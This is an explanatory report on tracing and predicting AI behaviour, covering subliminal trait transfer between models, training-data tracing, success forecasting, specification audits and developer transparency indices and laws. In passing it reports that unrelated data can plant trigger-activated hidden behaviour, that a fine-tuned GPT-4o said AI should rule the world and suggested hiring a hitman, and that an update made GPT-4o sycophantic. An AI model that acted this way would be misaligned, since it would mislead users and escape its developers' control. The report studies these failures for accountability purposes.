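A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Its output on number tasks is *a* − *b*, and its "owl score" is 2*a* + *b*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises each weight in proportion to its effect on the owl score, so *a* goes up by 2 and *b* by 1. The student starts with the same original weights and is trained only to match the teacher's new number output, which has risen by 1. Standard training does this by raising *a* and lowering *b* by equal amounts.

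| | Change in *a* | Change in *b* | Change in number output | Change in owl score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | +2 | +1 | +1 | +5 |
| Student | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

The student's training didn't involve the owl score, but the score rose anyway, by a tenth as much as the teacher's. In a different model, where the owl score was *a* + 2*b*, the same training would have lowered it by 0.5. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that traits passed reliably between real models only when the models began with the same or closely matched weights. They also prove that if teacher and student start out identical and the teacher takes one small training step, a small step of imitation, on any data, moves the student in a direction that agrees with the teacher's, except in rare cases where it has no effect. The proof doesn't show how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps.

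Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model. Nief and colleagues couldn't repeat this analysis on OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which limited what they could predict.

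*Subliminal Steering* (2026), however, reports that transfer can survive full fine-tuning. Its teacher model got the trait through direct changes to its activations rather than instructions in words, so both results may be correct. Other work suggests that the effect is fairly general. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight kinds of task it tested, and offers a way to detect and prevent it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that unrelated data can also pass on abilities, such as counting letters, and hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

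You can't always predict a student model's trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that training sometimes shifted a student more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's own.

Traceability still helps here if it covers where the data came from. Suppose the supplier trains the bank's assistant on repayment tables that an older model generated. Reading the tables would reveal nothing. But if the record showed that the older model had the same starting weights as the assistant, and that the supplier withdrew it for giving customers bad advice, the supplier would have good reason to test the assistant for the same fault. For this reason, Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and data. The supplier still couldn't predict from the record what the tests would find.

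### Matching an answer to training text

Tracing works better when a model repeats text from its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a language model's outputs back to trillions of tokens of training text. The tool looks for the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in that text, whereas an attribution graph follows the calculations inside the model.

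The search is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. As with a dictionary, each comparison can rule out half of the remaining entries, so about 40 comparisons are enough to search a trillion positions. The tool then ranks the documents that contain the matches.

Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly tells an applicant that there is a 25-euro fee for early repayment, and a search finds the same sentence in a leaflet from 2019. Staff now have a likely explanation for the mistake. They can also predict others, because the assistant may well repeat the leaflet's other outdated fees. In cases like this, traceability and predictability, the two halves of the Jyväskylä definition, support each other.

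However, small changes in wording can defeat the method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke up the match.

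Matching text also doesn't prove a cause. The sentence about the fee may appear in 300 documents, and the assistant might have produced it without the leaflet. A worse problem is that training data can change an answer without resembling it. If a model trained on insecure code says that AI should rule the world, a text search may find that idea in an old science-fiction story, but it won't find the 6,000 coding tasks that led to the answer. Similarly, the data that made a student model prefer owls consists entirely of numbers.

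### Forecasting success from past results

Another approach is to predict what a system will do without tracing the causes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* sets out a framework for this. It defines the problem as estimating

P(*V* | *H*)

where *V* is whether a future output will be valid, meaning correct or otherwise acceptable, and *H* is the history so far. The history includes the tasks, systems and users, and which earlier outputs were valid. It is a kind of record, but one about performance, and it doesn't have to include how anyone built the system. *PredictaBoard* (2025) adapts this framework for a benchmark of how predictable language models' scores are.

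The bank could start with 5,000 of its assistant's past answers that staff have marked right or wrong. If 90% are right, then 90% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next answer will be right. If only 60% are right for questions about early repayment, the bank can use 60% for those, without knowing why they are harder. But this method doesn't work when applicants ask about something new.

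*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to solve that problem by rating what tasks demand on 18 scales, which cover both abilities, such as quantitative reasoning, and areas of knowledge. A language model rates each task from 0 to 5 on each scale, using a detailed rubric (*Scales++*, 2025). Researchers compare these ratings with a system's results to work out its ability on the same scales. They can then train a separate model, called an assessor, to predict whether the system will succeed on a task it has never attempted.

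Suppose the bank's assistant is right on 95% of tasks rated 2 for quantitative reasoning, 50% of those rated 3 and 10% of those rated 4. An applicant asks how much interest they would save by repaying half of a loan after 14 months, a question rated 4. The bank should expect a wrong answer even if nobody has asked about partial repayment before, and it could send the question to an employee instead.

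The paper reports high predictive power both on new questions from familiar benchmarks (in distribution) and on tasks and benchmarks that the assessor hasn't seen (out of distribution). The second result is more useful to the bank, because its applicants will ask kinds of questions that staff haven't tested. The method also gives a forecaster a reason to expect failure, which is that the task demands more than the system can do. This explains much less than a trace of the calculation would, but it is often enough to decide whether to rely on an answer.

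Forecasts of success leave out some of what people want to predict. A forecast that an assistant will probably get a sum wrong doesn't show whether it will admit that it can't do the sum or confidently give a figure that is wrong by 2,000 euros. Ability scales also seem poorly suited to predicting emergent misalignment, because GPT-4o could give decent marriage advice before it was trained on insecure code, and its later suggestion to hire a hitman was not a failure of quantitative reasoning.

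### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model with a high average score can also be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Over repeated tries, those five got every variant right every time in only 85.8% of families on average.

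Whether that drop is large depends on what it is compared with. If the test involves four tries at each of four variants, a model has to be right 16 times in a row. A model that was right 97% of the time, with random errors, would manage this for only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of families. The top models did much better than that, which suggests their errors are concentrated in certain families, just as the loan model's errors were all about people with short credit records. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the bank should be warier of letting its assistant read photographs of payslips than typed figures.

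Kelly and colleagues looked for weak spots, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Their scores therefore don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The weaker models were also far less consistent than the best ones. For each of the 18 models, they compared the share of families it solved at least once in several tries with the share it solved every time, and the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A model at the high end of that range would be able to answer most of the bank's applicants correctly, but the bank couldn't rely on it to do so.

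### Published rules for a model's behaviour

Developers can also make a model more predictable by announcing how it is supposed to behave. OpenAI publishes a "model specification", which contains strict limits, such as avoiding extremist content, and looser aims, such as expressing empathy. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a set of principles that it calls a constitution. Members of the public who know nothing about training data or weights can use these documents to guess what a model will do.

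A specification describes how a model should behave, so it is a reliable basis for predicting behaviour only to the extent that the developer's training makes the model follow it. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. Users who had relied on the document would have expected more honest feedback than they got.

*SpecEval* (2025), which reports this case, systematically tests whether models adhere to developers' specifications. One language model writes prompts to test each statement in a specification, the model under test responds, and another model judges whether the response complies. The audit used 2,360 prompts based on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and covered 16 models from six developers. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, it compares a model's behaviour directly with a published promise.

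An applicant couldn't conclude from a 95% adherence score, though, that the model would follow its specification 95% of the time in ordinary use. The prompts exist to test the rules and may be unusually hard or unusually obvious. The judge can also be wrong. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.6 between a language model's ratings of harmful answers and human ratings. Developers also revise their models and specifications often, so the 2025 results may not apply to the versions people use now.

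Even a system that always followed a rule to express empathy could reply to a refused applicant in many different ways. A narrower rule, such as "never tell applicants whether the bank will approve them", permits less but makes behaviour much easier to predict, and a tester can check it with a few hundred conversations.

A developer's specification may also stop describing a model once another company has trained it further. Fine-tuning on the 6,000 coding tasks was enough to make GPT-4o recommend murder, which OpenAI's rules don't allow. If the supplier fine-tunes a model on the bank's old correspondence, the bank should run its tests on the fine-tuned version and repeat them after every update.

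## What developers record and disclose in practice

Testing every update and keeping the records to trace every fault takes a lot of work. The Jyväskylä researchers designed their framework partly to find out whether companies do such work, and used it in interviews and a survey published in 2019 and 2020. These studies predate today's language models, so they are mainly of historical interest, but they are unusual in asking developers about both traceability and predictability. Most newer studies look only at what companies publish.

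### Worries about surprises

For their study of autonomous systems, Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies, from a healthcare software firm with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. They recorded each person's concerns and what the company had done about them, because concern without action suggests little commitment.

All six worried that their system might behave unpredictably, and all could name some response. One company validated its models, and another ran its system only in confined spaces. The healthcare firm had removed functions and limited its use of machine learning. Its development lead said this had reduced unexplained results, and that the team had explained every faulty result so far. These limits made the system easier to predict and its failures easier to trace.

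Plans for responding to surprises were often weaker. One company had backup systems, but both interviewees at another talked about apologising and being willing to react.

All five companies wanted their own developers to understand the system, but only three had acted on this, for example by spending time studying the training data. Four were concerned about development transparency, and all four had acted on it, mostly by documenting their work. Documentation was probably easier, since software teams write it anyway. By contrast, a developer at the vehicle company said it was hard to explain directly why its neural network had made a decision.

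The developers saw little reason to give users technical details. One said that workers at a paper plant didn't need to know what happened inside the system. Yet the developers also tended to place the main responsibility on users, whom they expected to judge the system's suggestions critically. These views are hard to reconcile, because a loan officer, for example, can't sensibly overrule a score without some idea of when it is likely to be wrong.

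### Components that a team can't explain

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed eight people on three Finnish healthcare projects for *This is Just a Prototype* (2020). The projects were a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a diagnostic tool that used speech recognition, and an indoor navigation tool.

The first team had the mathematical expertise to develop its own algorithms, and it understood the algorithms it used in depth. The other two teams built on third-party components. They understood the parts they had written themselves, but not everything those parts relied on.

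All three teams kept good development records. They documented their code, used version control and had formal ways of making decisions. Two of the teams had development transparency without full system transparency. They could trace who had changed a line of code and when, but not how a third-party speech component had turned a patient's words into an output.

This problem came from the teams' choice of component, so better documentation of their own code would not have solved it. They would have needed either a different component or much more information from its supplier. The bank has the same problem with its network, and keeping careful minutes does not solve it.

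The three projects give teams good reason to record which options they considered and what they would be unable to explain if they chose each one. But three projects are too few to show that teams should always build their own algorithms, because the effect of the component can't be separated from the effects of the task and the team's skills. Recognising speech with an algorithm simple enough to understand is much harder than analysing statistics with one, and a team without mathematicians may have had no realistic alternative.

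None of the projects formally required transparency. The first team achieved it for business reasons, and managers on the other projects gave it no resources. No team had a plan for unexpected behaviour once the system was in use. Even on the transparent project, a consultant said the system "doesn't really make mistakes" because algorithms did the calculations. An algorithm can calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer, as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma.

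Several interviewees said they were only making a prototype. Vakkuri and colleagues reply that prototypes influence the final product and that some early design decisions are hard to undo.

### What 211 companies said about themselves

For *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020) surveyed 249 people at 211 software companies, 106 of which developed AI systems.

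Most respondents thought their systems were predictable, but 34% of the companies had run into problems because a system did something unexpected. These findings may be consistent, although Vakkuri and colleagues see a possible contradiction. A system can be predictable nearly all the time and still do something unexpected once in five years. The 34% figure also depends on how many systems each company has. If each system had a 4% chance of ever causing such a problem, a company with ten independent systems would have about a one in three chance of at least one problem.

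Forty-eight percent of the companies had a fallback plan for unexpected behaviour, and 43% said they could trace decisions back to individuals. Of those who answered the question about documentation, 26% said it was scarce or nonexistent. Another 43% considered documentation sufficient if it met the mandatory standards.

The researchers themselves doubted the 43% figure for tracing decisions. In answers to the survey's open questions, many of these companies described working practices that didn't suggest they could trace decisions so well. Respondents may have been thinking of version control, which shows who last edited a file. This would help a company find the engineer who changed a threshold, but not the manager who asked for the change.

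Answers about predictability are even harder to judge, because most respondents had some influence over how their company's software worked, and they probably knew more about it than its users did.

The sample was also uneven, with 111 Finnish companies and 53 American ones, and the American respondents came from a commercial survey panel. Answers from the two countries were similar, but they may not be typical of companies elsewhere. The published percentages combine companies that developed AI with companies that didn't, so the 34% figure doesn't measure how often AI behaves unexpectedly.

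The researchers combined the two groups because they gave similar answers, which the researchers took as a sign that companies treat AI as just another feature. This is plausible, but the questions may also have been too general to reveal a difference. Someone could report unexpected behaviour whether an accounting program crashed or a neural network turned down the wrong applicants.

### What the makers of large models publish

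More recent studies don't rely on companies' opinions of their own practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each, to score 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the developer responds.

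Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public sources and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored no higher than 32, even though all three published model weights.

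The average score had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling in 2025. Some of this fall comes from a harder test, in which 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only 9 were unchanged. The companies assessed also differed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. This matters because a company can reveal things in its own report that outsiders would never find.

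But some companies did become less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025.

Companies scored lowest on training data, earning 15% of the available points for describing properties such as its size and languages. They earned 25% for data about how people use their models and 26% for information about computing power. Google told the researchers that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers.

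The results for individual indicators are more useful here than the totals, because the totals combine information that would help people trace a model's behaviour with information that would help them predict it.

| Information | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Log of changes to the model | 13 | Tracing |
| Other models it derives from | 7 | Tracing |
| Size of the training data | 5 | Tracing |
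| How the teams behind it are organised | 3 | Tracing |
| Results of capability tests | 12 | Predicting |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 | Predicting |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 | Checking the results |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 | Checking the results |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 | Interpreting the results |

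The missing information in the last row limits what anyone can predict from the capability results. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test questions right, but 400 of the questions were in its training data and it had memorised the answers. It got 500 of the other 600 right, or 83%. A bank that expected 90% accuracy on new questions from its applicants would be overestimating the model, and no company published enough about the overlap between test and training data for the bank to correct its estimate.

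The row about other models is important for tracing hidden traits that a model may have picked up from a related one. Six of the 13 companies didn't adequately disclose which models their own were derived from.

A company can earn a point in the Index without having the information. Wan and colleagues generally award one if the company says that it lacks a figure and names whoever holds it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used. This seems fair, because an investigator then knows where to look next. But the point rewards the company's candour, and the investigator still has to persuade the cloud provider to share the figure.

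### Agents built on someone else's model

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. It has 45 fields for each agent, filled in from public information and correspondence with developers, and includes no tests of the agents' behavior.

The 2025 AI Agent Index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety fields. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the index found no information about outside testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

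Nearly all the agents relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so many of their makers were in the same position as the healthcare teams that used third-party components. For example, HubSpot's agent builder runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers use it to set up agents for their own businesses. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the model. If one of these agents makes a mistake, an investigator may need records from OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer.

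Tests of the underlying model aren't enough to predict how an agent will behave. Suppose the bank's assistant always quotes the right interest rate in conversation. If the bank then lets it update customers' files, it might write the rate into the wrong customer's file, and no test of its answers would have revealed this. Only four of the 30 agents had published evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

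The agents did somewhat better on traceability. Ten gave users a detailed trace of their actions and their written reasoning, and another six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Users can see from the trace which file the agent opened and what it changed, but the written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the decision.

Developers give less information to people affected by an agent's actions. Six agents' requests to websites looked much like those of an ordinary person using Chrome. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. A shop that received 500 false orders from one of the other agents might have trouble proving that an agent had placed them.

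In the Index, Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they can't find any public information, and "None" only when they can confirm that something doesn't exist. An empty field therefore doesn't show that a developer did nothing. Staufer and colleagues sent the companies their entries to correct, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some of the others may well have run safety tests and not published the results.

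### Companies outside the AI industry

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers a much wider range of companies, presumably including many that, like the bank, buy AI rather than build it. Its data comes from public disclosures and survey responses by 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

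The UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice* reports that 44% of the companies said they had an AI strategy, while one in ten had publicly committed to following a governance framework. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% carried out no AI impact assessments and that fewer than one in ten assessed ethics or human rights. The data comes from what companies disclosed or reported, so some of the 72% may have carried out assessments without mentioning them.

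These figures measure whether companies have policies and procedures, not whether anyone can trace a decision or predict a system's behaviour. The bank could have an AI strategy, a governance framework and an impact assessment and still be unable to say why it chose the network. However, according to the report's summary on The Living Library, transparency should go beyond technical descriptions to show who makes decisions and how ethical problems are escalated. This is close to development transparency in the Jyväskylä framework.

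### What California makes developers publish

Laws now require some disclosure. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, in addition to the documentation they must provide to authorities. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

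These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This helps with one kind of traceability, because anyone can compare the versions and read the company's explanation.

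All the developers covered must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify one. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. These results could help people predict some extreme behaviour, such as whether a model would give useful help to someone making a biological weapon, but they wouldn't help the bank predict how often the model will get an early repayment fee wrong.

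SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish where their training data came from or who made each design decision. They can remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years. Reports of serious safety incidents go to a state office rather than directly to the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns more broadly that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients. Investigators with access to the private reports may be able to trace more than before, even if the public learns nothing new from them.

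### Counting documents and testing them

Only the Jyväskylä studies directly covered both traceability and predictability, but they measured developers' opinions. The newer projects have better evidence, but on the narrower subject of what companies disclose. The reproducibility parts of the Foundation Model Transparency Index come closest to testing a company's claims, because outsiders can rerun an evaluation with the published code and prompts. However, the researchers check only that a company has released these materials, and a successful rerun would confirm an old result without showing how the model will handle a new question.

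A company could therefore score high even if nobody can predict how its model will behave. IBM's score of 95 means that it disclosed far more about its Granite model than OpenAI did about o3, but people may be no better at predicting what Granite will do. A company that scored 14 might still keep internal records good enough to trace any fault within an hour.

Researchers could test how much published documents improve predictability by comparing people's forecasts of a model's behavior with and without the documents, much as they test models' explanations. If the forecasts were correct 74% of the time with the documents and 71% without, the documents would have added 3 percentage points, however many indicators they satisfied.

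To test traceability, an auditor could pick 20 known faults and ask the company to trace each one to the data, component or decision that caused it. This would take more work than checking whether a document exists, and the auditor would need access to confidential records. But the company could show that its records work by publishing only the result, such as "17 out of 20", without giving the records to its competitors.
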